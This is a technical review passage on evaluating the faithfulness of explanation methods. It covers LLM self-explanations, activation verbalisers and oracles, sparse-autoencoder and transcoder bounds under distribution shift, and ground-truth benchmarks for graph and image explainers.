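A language model can also explain its own predictions when a user asks which word mattered most. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two sizes of the model Tulu-2 to do this. To find the reference word for a text $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$, they replaced each word $w$ in turn with a redaction marker and computed

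$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}),$$

where $x_{-w}$ is the text with $w$ redacted. The word with the largest fall in probability became the training target. They call these targets "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has access to a truly faithful explanation.

One study trained a separate model for each of three styles of explanation. The attribution model names the word its prediction depends on, the redaction model rewrites the text with that word blanked out, and the counterfactual model changes a word so that its prediction would flip. An explanation counts as faithful if the edit it gives or implies does flip the prediction.

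On Sentiment140, a set of tweets, training raised the attribution score of the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.140 to 0.255. The same training also raised the score on tasks the model had not been trained to explain, by 0.072 on SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and by 0.044 on AGNews (sorting news by topic). Training directly on those tasks raised the scores by 0.122 and 0.096, so training on Sentiment140 gave roughly half the benefit. In the redaction and counterfactual styles, the models performed poorly on tasks they had not been trained on.

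Transfer between explanation styles was more consistent. On Sentiment140, a model trained only to name words also became better at redacting and rewriting. So the ability to express an explanation in several ways does not mean that a model can explain a new kind of decision.

The low scores are partly due to the test itself. Even the reference words flipped only 30.4% of predictions in a sample of 1,000 tweets. A tweet that contains both "hate" and "awful" may still be classified as negative if only one of them is removed, and an explanation that names "hate" then counts as unfaithful.

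A more serious problem is that the target model and the explainer are the same network, so training changes both. In Doi and colleagues' results for the 13-billion-parameter model, attribution training lowered classification accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7% on AGNews and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI, although they report no significant drop. If training also made predictions easier to overturn, redacting almost any word would flip more of them, and the score would rise even if the explanations were no better. Redacting random words before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this.

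### Right answers from the explainer's own knowledge

Verbalisation methods insert a target model's hidden states into a second language model, the verbaliser, which answers questions about them. Suppose the target model has read "United States" and the verbaliser, asked for the country's currency, answers "dollar". The hidden states may have contained the currency, or they may have contained only the country's name and the verbaliser supplied the currency from its own knowledge. The answer is right in both cases, but in the second it reveals only what text the target model was given.

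In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) first tested how well a model answers questions when given the original text without any hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 64% correct over six kinds of fact, the same as a verbaliser fine-tuned to read hidden states. With Ministral-8B, the plain model scored 68% and the verbaliser 61%.

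They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states and passed only this reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model identified currencies correctly 82% of the time and athletes' sports 76% of the time, compared with 79% and 84% for the verbaliser. A verbaliser could therefore answer many of these questions by recovering the input text and using facts it learned in training.

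To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies, which the verbaliser had never seen. In one version, each person's country, food and other attributes fitted their name, and the fine-tuned verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers agreed better with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones that the target model had been trained on, so it was guessing from the names. With made-up names and attributes, it got nothing right.

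The zero result is weaker evidence than the shuffled result. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states recovered the made-up attributes only 18% to 38% of the time, even with at most ten options for each, so the hidden states may have contained little information about them for any explainer to report. In the shuffled version, however, the verbaliser gave answers that contradicted what the target model had been taught.

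The last experiment instead taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target model. A faithful verbaliser should then have scored zero. The fine-tuned verbaliser averaged 27% over the six attributes, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Some of these correct answers must be lucky guesses, since there were few options. But the target model had never seen those options, so even the guesses came from the verbaliser.

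The researchers conclude that a verbaliser may need training on the same data as the target model, and that evaluations should use facts that only one of the two models has learned. When both have learned the same facts, the verbaliser gives the same answer whether it draws on its own knowledge or reads the target model, and neither the training loss nor the test score distinguishes the two cases. The answers differ when the target model has learned something else, for example after a company fine-tunes it on internal documents.

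### Newer controls for verbalisers

*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced verbalisers meant for general use, trained on a mixture of tasks such as classifying a text, predicting neighbouring tokens and answering questions about a system prompt. Other researchers trained one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It scored between 84.1% and 92.5% on three classification tasks held out from training, where guessing would score 50%. They took this as a sign that it had learned to read hidden states in general. But the tasks were to identify a text's language, its topic and whether something was singular or plural. These are all properties of the input text, so the objection from Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues still applies.

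A harder test fine-tunes the target model to have a secret word that the input text does not reveal. Even here, a verbaliser can be right by chance. As a control, the same paper counts how often the verbaliser's descriptions mention each secret word for models trained on other words. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word, so the verbaliser would often seem right about a model whose secret was "book" even if it had detected nothing.

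Oracles can also fail to name concepts that are present in the hidden states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. It distinguishes between whether a concept can be decoded from the hidden states and whether the oracle names it, so an oracle's failure to name a concept does not prove that the concept is absent.

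Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that the oracles' answers come without any measure of confidence. They compared five ways of adding one, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. Having the oracle score every candidate answer worked best, giving higher accuracy and separating right from wrong answers most clearly. This method requires the auditor to list the possible answers in advance, which is hardest when the target model has learned something unexpected.

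### A bound based on second moments

Sparse autoencoders can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies them along with transcoders, which reconstruct the output of one part of a layer from its input. Both explain hidden states through a fixed dictionary of directions rather than scoring input features. The paper examines how far the directions that matter can move when the inputs change.

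Let $h(X) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ be the hidden state that the explainer reconstructs for an input $X$. Its second-moment matrix is

$$M = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,h(X)^\top\bigr].$$

Write $M_{\text{ID}}$ for this average over the explainer's training distribution and $M_{\text{OOD}}$ for the average over the new inputs. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which hidden states are largest on average. Let $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ be the projections onto the top $r$ of these directions for each matrix. The first result bounds the distance between them:

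$$\lVert \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{ID}} \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{ID}}}\, \lVert M_{\text{OOD}} - M_{\text{ID}} \rVert_F, \qquad \gamma_{\text{ID}} = \lambda_r(M_{\text{ID}}) - \lambda_{r+1}(M_{\text{ID}}) > 0.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lambda_r$ is the $r$-th largest eigenvalue. Lim and colleagues call the distance from $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ to the explainer's own projection, $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$, the faithfulness gap. $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ covers the $r$ main directions of the explainer's dictionary. If $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ equals $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$, the bound applies directly. Otherwise, one has to add the distance between the two.

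A second result links the gap to the part of the hidden states that a projection loses, $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\lVert h(X) - \Pi h(X)\rVert^2$, averaged over the new inputs:

$$L(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{OOD}}) \le \frac{\lambda_1(M_{\text{OOD}}) - \lambda_d(M_{\text{OOD}})}{2}\, \lVert \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

Together, the two results guarantee that if the second moments barely change, a well-aligned dictionary loses little more than the best projection of the same rank.

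An upper bound gives no such information when the shift is large. For example, in two dimensions with $r = 1$, suppose $M_{\text{ID}}$ has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $\gamma_{\text{ID}} = 1$. If the first entry falls to 1.9, the bound limits the gap to 0.2. If the new inputs instead double both entries, the bound becomes 4.47, although no gap in this example can exceed 1.41. The actual gap is zero because the main direction has not moved. A large shift therefore allows a large gap but does not imply one. The bound also concerns averages, so it cannot identify which inputs have bad explanations.

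Lim and colleagues tested the first result on a small network whose inputs they rotated and rescaled by increasing amounts. The correlation between the second-moment shift and the gap between $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ was 0.993. Some correlation was expected, because both quantities grew as the rotation and rescaling increased. Neither quantity depends on the explainer, so the correlation does not measure faithfulness.

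The assumption that the dictionary matches $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$ holds only partly on real language models. With $r = 64$, two projections can be at most 11.31 apart. Even on the training distribution, the distance between the dictionary's projection and $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$ was 5.89 for the GPT-2 Small transcoder and 7.73 for the Pythia-1.4B transcoder. For the sparse autoencoders, it was 9.76 and 9.95, close to the maximum.

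The proposed remedy, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), rotates the dictionary towards the new main directions and can then refit it to about 2,000 hidden states from the new inputs. The table gives the results for transcoders. Comprehensiveness is normalised as in the review experiments, but here it measures how much removing the top 32 dictionary features changes the predicted token's score. It can exceed 1 because the remaining features may lower that score.

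| Target model and new inputs | Gap before adaptation | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness with GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, newer web text | 6.17 | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 9.79 | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that induce false answers | 9.97 | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web text | 8.72 | 1.091 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 10.75 | 0.828 | 1.652 |
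| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 10.46 | 1.021 | 1.693 |

GAE improved comprehensiveness in all six settings and in the six with sparse autoencoders. But the size of the gap predicts comprehensiveness poorly. For GPT-2 Small, the gap was much larger on financial filings than on newer web text, yet the unadapted explainer scored about the same on both. Normalised scores from different datasets are hard to compare, so this result alone does not refute the geometric account.

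Testing GAE's steps separately is more direct because the data stay fixed. On GPT-2 Small, with the prompts that induce false answers, rotating the dictionary without refitting it reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without the rotation left a gap of 5.88 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.85, while both steps together raised it to 0.96. The rotation evidently helps the refit, but on its own it made the explanations less faithful by this measure, even though it removed the gap that the theorem bounds.

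## What a test with known ground truth can show

Comprehensiveness and similar scores provide only indirect evidence about an explanation. A more direct test compares the explanation with an attribution that researchers already know to be right. But "ground truth" covers three kinds of such attribution, which can disagree about the same prediction.

### Planted features, computed attributions and human rationales

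Suppose researchers generate artificial loan records in which repayment depends only on two features, income and payment history, which are the planted truth. In these records, people who have held their jobs longer earn more, and the target model has learned to rely on time in job instead of income. Its exact Shapley values then credit time in job and payment history. Loan officers who mark the reasons for a decision might choose all three features. A benchmark could use any of these answers as ground truth, and the choice would affect which explainer scores best.

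Agreement with planted features shows that an explainer finds what determines the label in the data. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the target model relies on the same features. Comparing the explainer's output with attributions computed exactly from the target model avoids this assumption, and it tests whether the explainer reports those attributions correctly even if the model's predictions are poor. But exact computation requires either few features or a model whose workings are known.

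Agreement with human rationales shows only that an explanation is plausible. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every X-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model will learn to detect the cross, and a correct attribution map will highlight it, so a user who expects the tumour to be highlighted will judge the map to be bad.

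Human rationales are more useful for studying a target model once there is other evidence that the explainer is faithful. De Cao and colleagues compared DiffMask's output for a sentiment classifier with annotations of each word's sentiment. The classifier seemed to rely most on strongly positive and negative words, much as people do. De Cao and colleagues treated this as a finding about the classifier and used an artificial task as evidence that DiffMask is faithful.

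### Counting digits

In that task, a network receives up to ten digits and two query digits, such as 8 and 1, and decides whether 8 occurs more often than 1. Each position has a 50% chance of being one of the two query digits. De Cao's team generated 10,000 examples from more than ten billion possible sequences, so the network could not succeed by memorising sequences.

The network's feed-forward layer takes each digit together with the query and outputs a hidden state of only two numbers. A recurrent layer then processes these states from left to right, and a linear classifier turns the recurrent layer's final state into an answer. Test accuracy was above 99%.

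De Cao and colleagues plotted the two-dimensional hidden states and found that a straight line separated those of queried digits from those of other digits. They inferred that the feed-forward layer marks which digits matter and the recurrent layer counts them. If so, the correct attribution gives equal credit to the hidden states of all queried digits and none to the rest.

They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69, to measure how far each method was from this attribution. The methods included exact erasure, which searches each input separately for the smallest sufficient set, and two that add noise to hidden states, one by Schulz et al. and one by Guan et al.

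| Method | Average divergence from the ground truth |
|---|---|
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| Schulz and others | 0.18 |
| Guan and others | 0.24 |
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |

Erasure always kept a single digit that preserved the prediction and discarded everything else. Giving one digit all the credit produces a divergence of 0.22 if the sequence contains two queried digits and 0.32 if it contains three, so erasure's average of 0.27 is about what this mistake would cause on short sequences. Integrated gradients has the same average but does not search for a smallest set of digits, so the two methods may be making different mistakes.

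### Counting coloured edges

The test for GraphMask uses star graphs, in which coloured edges connect a central node with 6 to 12 outer nodes. Given a query of two colours, such as black and blue, the network predicts whether the graph has more edges of the first colour than the second. The trained network classified every example correctly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues define the ground truth as exactly the edges of the two queried colours.

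In the table, precision is the percentage of kept edges that belong to the ground truth, recall is the percentage of ground-truth edges that the method kept, and F1 combines the two. GNNExplainer learns a separate soft mask for each graph.

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask, amortised | 99.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| Information bottleneck | 52.6 | 55.3 | 51.5 |
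| GraphMask without amortisation | 41.2 | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GNNExplainer | 28.7 | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Erasure search | 28.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 |

When black edges outnumber blue ones, the network gives the same answer if only one black edge is left, so erasure search keeps one and drops the rest. It ties for the highest precision, but its recall is 16.7%, or one relevant edge in six.

Amortisation raised GraphMask's F1 score by 58 points, but it does not guarantee a good result. Schlichtkrull's team adapted Schulz and others' information bottleneck method into an amortised version, in which a trained network uses the same kind of information as GraphMask's classifier to predict which messages to keep. This version's F1 score was only 52.6.

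Integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and the information bottleneck output scores, so the researchers converted them to masks using the cut-off for each method that gave the highest F1 score on validation data. This requires the ground truth, so it is impossible on a real task. Even with this cut-off, integrated gradients lost accuracy in the conversion, because its scores varied with the number of edges and no single cut-off suited every graph. Its result of 90.8 therefore partly reflects the conversion from scores to a mask.

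### From a correct answer to a faithful explanation

The argument from these results to faithfulness has five steps:

1. The target model solves the task.
2. The task and the architecture leave only one way to solve it.
3. Therefore, the features that the target model uses are known.
4. The explainer picks out those features.
5. Therefore, the explainer is faithful on this target model and these inputs.

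Accuracy on held-out data supports the first step. The star-graph network made no errors, but the digit network may have miscounted in up to 1% of sequences.

The network's architecture makes the second step stronger for the star graphs. Every node starts with the same representation, built from the query alone, so the message along an edge depends only on the query and the edge's colour. The network adds up these messages at the centre, so every black edge must contribute the same amount. An explanation that keeps one black edge and drops four others therefore misdescribes the network.

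The recurrent layer in the digit task has more freedom because it reads the digits in order. No sequence has more than ten digits, so if six are 8s, at most four can be 1s. A network that ignored everything after the sixth 8 would still answer every query correctly. Such sequences are rare and would hardly change the average divergence, but because of them, perfect accuracy does not prove that the network counts every queried digit.

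If a line separates queried digits from the others in the plot of hidden states, the recurrent layer has the information it needs to ignore the others, but it may not do so. Inserting extra unqueried digits and recording how the output changes would test more directly whether it ignores them.

The third step also requires a definition of what it means to use a feature. Suppose that in a star-graph network each black edge sends the message (1, 0), each blue edge sends (0, 1), and every other edge sends (1, 1). The network adds the messages and compares the two totals, which gives the correct answer to every query. The other edges raise both totals equally, so they never affect the comparison. Whether the network uses these edges depends on whether "using" a feature means that it affects the answer or only that it affects the computation.

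Shapley values also differ from the ground truth in these tests. For example, a network might receive the digits 8, 8 and 1 and output 1 if there are more 8s than 1s, and 0 otherwise. If an unqueried digit replaces each removed one, each 8 has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the 1 has a value of −1/3. Taking absolute values and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the ground truth is 1/3 for each digit. An explainer that returned exact Shapley values would therefore have a divergence of about 0.01 on this sequence, even though it described the network correctly.

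The difference is larger for methods that identify only evidence for the prediction. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) finds that, on simple models, a rule that marks edges with positive gradients approximates GNNExplainer. When black edges outnumber blue ones, such a rule would leave out the blue edges because they are evidence against the answer, even though the ground truth includes them because the network has to count them.

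The fourth step relies on the measured scores. DiffMask's score of 0.00 applies only to hidden states after the feed-forward layer. When DiffMask can access only the layer below, it spreads its attribution evenly over the whole sequence. De Cao and colleagues consider this correct too, because the network has not yet compared the digits with the query at that point. The conclusion in the fifth step applies only to these small networks and to inputs like those tested.

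### When the planted truth is not the model's rule

Most of the debate about the second step concerns benchmarks for graph explainers. A typical dataset consists of random graphs attached to a small pattern called a motif. The motif determines the label, and its nodes or edges serve as the ground truth. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) criticised this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

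Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises several objections to testing explainers against a planted ground truth. One is that a network's bias term can make one class the default. If some graphs contain a house-shaped motif and the others a ring, a network can detect only the house and output "ring" whenever the house is absent. An explainer that highlights the ring would then match the planted truth perfectly, although the network does not detect rings. Other objections are that trivial methods can find some planted motifs, and that a network may be too inaccurate, or its architecture too poorly suited to the task, to have learned the planted rule.

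A network can be right about every graph without recognising the shapes it contains. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and each network classified all the training, validation and test graphs correctly. But in three of the datasets, the average number of edges per node (the average degree) is enough to separate the classes. A house has six edges and a five-node ring has five, so graphs with a house have an average degree of 2.08 and graphs with a ring have exactly 2.

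For this rule, they defined a second ground truth, the nodes with more than three edges. The table shows how well explanations from class activation mapping (CAM), which scores each node by its contribution to the output, agree with each ground truth. A score of 1 means every ground-truth node ranks above every other node, and ranking nodes at random gives about 0.5. GESN is a recursive network with mostly untrained weights, and GIN and GC are convolutional networks.

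| Dataset | GESN, motif | GESN, degree | GIN, motif | GIN, degree | GC, motif | GC, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or no motif | 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| House or ring | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| Grid and house, or only one | 0.696 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.953 | 0.9 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule, so CAM would seem to explain it poorly if judged only against the motifs. They conclude that the convolutional networks generally learned to recognise the motifs, though GC on houses and rings looks like an exception, since its explanations fit the degree rule better.

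This evidence about individual networks is partly circular, because it relies on an explainer to identify which rule each network learned, and a different explainer can give a different answer. With integrated gradients, GIN's explanations on the grid dataset scored 0.863 against the motif and 1.0 against the high-degree nodes, the opposite order from CAM. Testing the networks on graphs where the two rules predict different labels would show which rule each one learned. But the ranges of average degree prove, without relying on any explainer, that a second perfect rule exists.

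An explainer can also match the planted truth when the target model has learned nothing. In a synthetic test in *Zorro* (2021), gradient-based methods scored best or nearly best at finding house motifs even when the network was untrained. Their success must have come from the structure of the graphs and the network's architecture.

Later benchmark designers largely accepted the criticism. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) agrees that a planted motif is the wrong standard for a network that does not rely on it. It also notes that random nodes or edges can match the ground truth in some older datasets, and it introduces a graph generator designed to avoid the problems Faber's team identified. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) still uses only synthetic data, because evaluation needs a ground truth, but recommends that designers look for shortcuts.

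*GInX-Eval* (2023) tests whether the planted edges matter to a network by evaluating the planted truth and its inverse alongside the explainers. Its results largely support the planted truth on its datasets, which include the houses and rings. But the only network tested on the synthetic data was GIN, whose CAM explanations also fitted the motif in the experiment by Fontanesi's team, so the result may not hold for GESN.

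Faber's team proposed their own tasks, including one about infection. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes this task as a random graph in which some nodes are infected, where the ground truth is the path from an infected node to the node in question. This is a better basis for the second step, because information in a message-passing network travels only along edges. If only one path connects an infected node to the node in question, a network that detects the infection must have used that path.

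### Controlling the background

Domeniconi and colleagues designed their images to rule out a shortcut. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* series. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that do not occur in training. The ground truth marks the shape. Because their four networks reached about 99% test accuracy, the researchers consider it reasonable to assume that the networks base their decisions on the marked regions.

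The synthetic images give a safer ground truth than natural photographs. Some birds are photographed almost exclusively in front of trees, so a classifier may rely on the trees, and the bird's outline is then the wrong ground truth. In the synthetic images, the background gives no information about the class, so a network cannot reach 99% accuracy by relying on it.

A feature can influence a prediction without being useful for it, so attribution to the background is not necessarily an error, although the researchers claim that it always is. A round face in the crowd might raise a network's score for "circle" in one image, and a faithful attribution would include that face. Empty and filled circles also differ only inside the outline, where an empty circle shows only background. A network may not use the whole shape either, since a single corner is enough to rule out a circle. The design shows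 where the useful information is, but not exactly which pixels each network uses.

That may be precise enough for comparing evaluation metrics, the benchmark's main purpose. The researchers applied ten attribution methods, none of them amortised, and measured how closely each metric correlated with the similarity between the attribution map and the ground truth. Average Drop, a version of sufficiency, had the weakest correlation. A map that highlights the entire image gets the best possible Average Drop score.

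### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers can build a network whose rule they know instead of inferring what a trained network does. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini et al., 2025) uses classifiers with hard-coded logic on synthetic graphs, according to *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), which extends the idea to real molecules. *WOMBAT* contains 14 graph networks whose weights the researchers set by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern. They tested each network on molecules with its pattern and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.

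This largely removes the uncertainty in the second step, because the researchers chose the rule. It also removes the masking problem, because setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect on these networks as deleting the atom. The third step still involves conventions. Some patterns require an atom to have a neighbour of any kind, and Matuszek and colleagues include such neighbours in the ground truth because their presence matters. For molecules without the pattern, they set every atom's label to zero, although the network had to check the atoms to find that the pattern was missing.

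Each network comes in two versions, which combine the final results for the atoms differently but make the same decisions. Integrated gradients ranked the ground-truth atoms perfectly for 1 of the 14 patterns with one version and for 11 with the other. Knowing a model's decision rule is therefore not enough to predict how well an explainer will work on it.

PGExplainer, an amortised successor to GNNExplainer, ranked no pattern perfectly in either version, and for most patterns it was hardly better than random. These networks are unusual, and the researchers do not claim that other architectures must fail in the same way. The results show that an amortised mask can fail on a network with a known rule, although GraphMask succeeded on the star graphs.

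### Refuting an explainer

A test of this kind can show that an explainer is unfaithful without full knowledge of the target model. One case in which the explainer clearly leaves out or adds something is enough, whereas confirming that it is faithful requires knowing every feature the model uses. For example, the star-graph network necessarily treats all black edges alike, so erasure search is wrong to single one out, whatever the network does with edges of other colours.

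Checking the output would not have revealed this error. Suppose a graph has four black edges and three blue ones, and the explanation consists of a single black edge. With only that edge, the network still predicts that black is more common, so the explanation passes a sufficiency test. Removing the edge leaves three of each colour and changes the prediction, so the explanation also passes a comprehensiveness test. But it omits six of the seven edges the network counted.

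## Why success on simple synthetic tasks may not carry over

GraphMask reproduced the ground truth on star graphs almost perfectly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied it to a question-answering network that they say is too complex for anyone to construct a reference attribution. The star-graph result is therefore part of the case for trusting GraphMask's masks on that network. It carries over only if the two tasks have similar inputs, the target models reach their predictions by similar mechanisms, and what the explainer has to learn is similarly difficult.

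### What has to be alike

The most obvious difference is in the inputs. A program draws the star graphs at random, with 6 to 12 edges each, so the explainer sees many examples of every colour. Words in natural text are correlated, and many are rare. For example, a reviewer who calls a film "dull" will often also call it "tedious". If a classifier relies on only one of these words, an explainer can credit the other with little penalty, as with the two features that always move together.

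The two networks also work differently. The star-graph network has one layer and adds up the messages, so it has to treat all black edges alike. The question-answering network has three graph layers and can connect two mentions of a person in several ways. One type of edge links identical strings, and another links mentions that a separate program has identified as referring to the same thing (coreference). Across the dataset, 32.4% of the coreference edges duplicate a string match, but only 2.3% of those that GraphMask kept do. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the network relies on coreference only in harder cases, where string matching fails. If GraphMask's results are correct, the same type of edge is unnecessary in most inputs and essential in a few, which doesn't happen in the star graphs.

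Information can also bypass the part of the network under study. In the semantic role labelling network, a recurrent layer processes the whole sentence before the graph layer does. GraphMask kept only 4% of this network's graph messages, compared with 16% in a version without the recurrent layer. The comparison is rough because the two versions also have different numbers of graph layers, but a mask over graph messages cannot show what the recurrent layer contributed.

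The explainer's learning problem is much easier on star graphs, where the input to GraphMask's classifier depends only on the query and the edge's colour. With five colours, for example, there are 20 queries and five possible edge colours, so the classifier has to learn 100 yes-or-no answers. In the question-answering network, one input can have thousands of edges, and the classifier receives vectors that combine the query with word meanings and, above the bottom layer, with messages from other nodes. Few of these vectors will occur twice, so the classifier has to generalise.

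*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that learned explainers such as PGExplainer fall short on complicated real datasets because they judge each edge from local information and because graph networks lose information when they combine messages. On real tasks, researchers may also have to guess the ground truth before training. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced PGExplainer, tests it on planted motifs and on molecules that may cause mutations, where it treats the chemical groups NH2 and NO2 as the motifs. According to *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), PGExplainer was trained only on mutagenic molecules with at least one of these groups. All other molecules were therefore outside the explainer's training distribution, even though the target model has to classify them.

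### One generator for training and testing

Most benchmarks with known ground truth generate one dataset and split it into training and test sets. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, generates tables of 5,000 rows and sets aside a fifth for testing. Testing on held-out rows can show whether an explainer has memorised its training data, but the test score estimates the same average over the same distribution as the training loss, so it doesn't measure how the explainer behaves on out-of-distribution inputs.

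Suppose an explainer that reads the whole star graph has learned to keep the edges of the queried colours if the graph has at most 12 edges, and otherwise to keep nothing. The generator never produces graphs with more than 12 edges, so this rule gives the same masks as the correct one on every graph it can produce. A test set of a million generated graphs would give both rules a perfect score. Exact ground truth makes the score on each graph reliable, but the test set still contains no graphs large enough to expose the error.

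Domeniconi and colleagues did use new backgrounds in their test images, but that shift affects the target model, and they tested no amortised explainer.

### A design with shifted star graphs

A stronger test would keep the ground truth but restrict the explainer's training data. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers would train the target model on graphs with 6 to 30 edges and on every query, but train the explainer only on graphs with 6 to 12 edges, or only on some of the queries. The larger graphs or the omitted queries would then be out-of-distribution for the explainer but not for the target model.

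Before scoring the explainer, researchers would have to check that the target model still counts correctly on the test graphs. If it doesn't, the planted truth no longer describes what the model does. The model could well miscount if it was trained only on small graphs. *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization* (2024) reports that graph networks became significantly less accurate when researchers changed the structure of a synthetic graph with 1,000 nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists graph size among the shifts that can break such a network.

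On star graphs, this check can cover every case, because the network's prediction depends only on the query and the number of edges of each colour. With five colours and 30 edges there are 46,376 combinations of counts, so 20 queries give fewer than a million cases. If the network is correct on all of them, edges of other colours never change its prediction, and one extra edge decides close cases such as 15 against 14.

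If the network makes mistakes, exact Shapley values can replace the planted truth. Calculating them for 30 edges would ordinarily take about a billion evaluations, but at most 16,807 are needed here because edges of the same colour are interchangeable.

The next step is to choose a shift that changes the explainer's inputs. Increasing the number of edges to 30 would not test GraphMask's classifier, which would treat each edge exactly as it does in a small graph. Only the second run of the target model would involve something new, because every dropped edge contributes a copy of the learned baseline, and a large graph can have more copies than any training graph had. A larger graph would test an explainer that reads the whole graph, or GraphMask on a deeper network, where a node's state depends on its neighbours from the second layer on.

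The classifier receives colour pairs that were absent from training. Suppose the explainer's training includes queries about red and queries about green, but none about both. The classifier will keep the right edges for the new pair if it has learned to compare an edge's colour with the query, but if it has only learned the answer for each combination, it has had no training on the ten combinations that involve this pair.

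GraphMask's training objective limits only the average divergence, so an explainer can fail on a rare colour and still meet the limit. Schlichtkrull and colleagues set this limit to 0.03. Suppose one training query in 1,000 involves purple, and the explainer drops every purple edge. Even if the divergence on these queries is 3, meaning the probability of a previously certain answer falls to 5%, the average rises by only 0.003, so the explainer can keep fewer edges and stay within the limit. A test set of 1,000 graphs from the same generator would contain about one purple query, so researchers would need a separate test set of purple queries to detect the failure reliably.

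### Published tests under shift

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) comes close to this design. The paper trained a five-layer network on 5,000 synthetic points, built explanations for it on the same data and then shifted the correlations, means or variances of the features. It measured the percentage drop in fidelity, which is the agreement between an explanation's predictions and the network's. The network stayed fixed, as it should, but agreement on predictions does not show that an explanation credits the right features. The labels were also random, so there is no planted rule to compare the explanations with.

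Lim and colleagues also increased the shift in steps in their experiment with rotated and rescaled inputs. The faithfulness gap and reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original hidden states both grew as the shift became more severe. The target model stayed the same, as the design requires, but the explainer does not score input features.

Work on graph explainers has begun to use shifted data for other purposes. *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses how to explain a network on graphs that differ from its training graphs. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations to guide the training of graph networks and measures how much this improves their predictions under shift, but an explanation can help train a new network without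 being faithful to an existing one.

### Richer image benchmarks

Researchers have also built more realistic tasks while keeping some control over the ground truth. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 40,000 small images. They varied how the class depends on the shapes, whether the shapes move and rotate, and whether the background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. For each task, they drew all the images from one generator and split them 90/5/5 into training, validation and test data.

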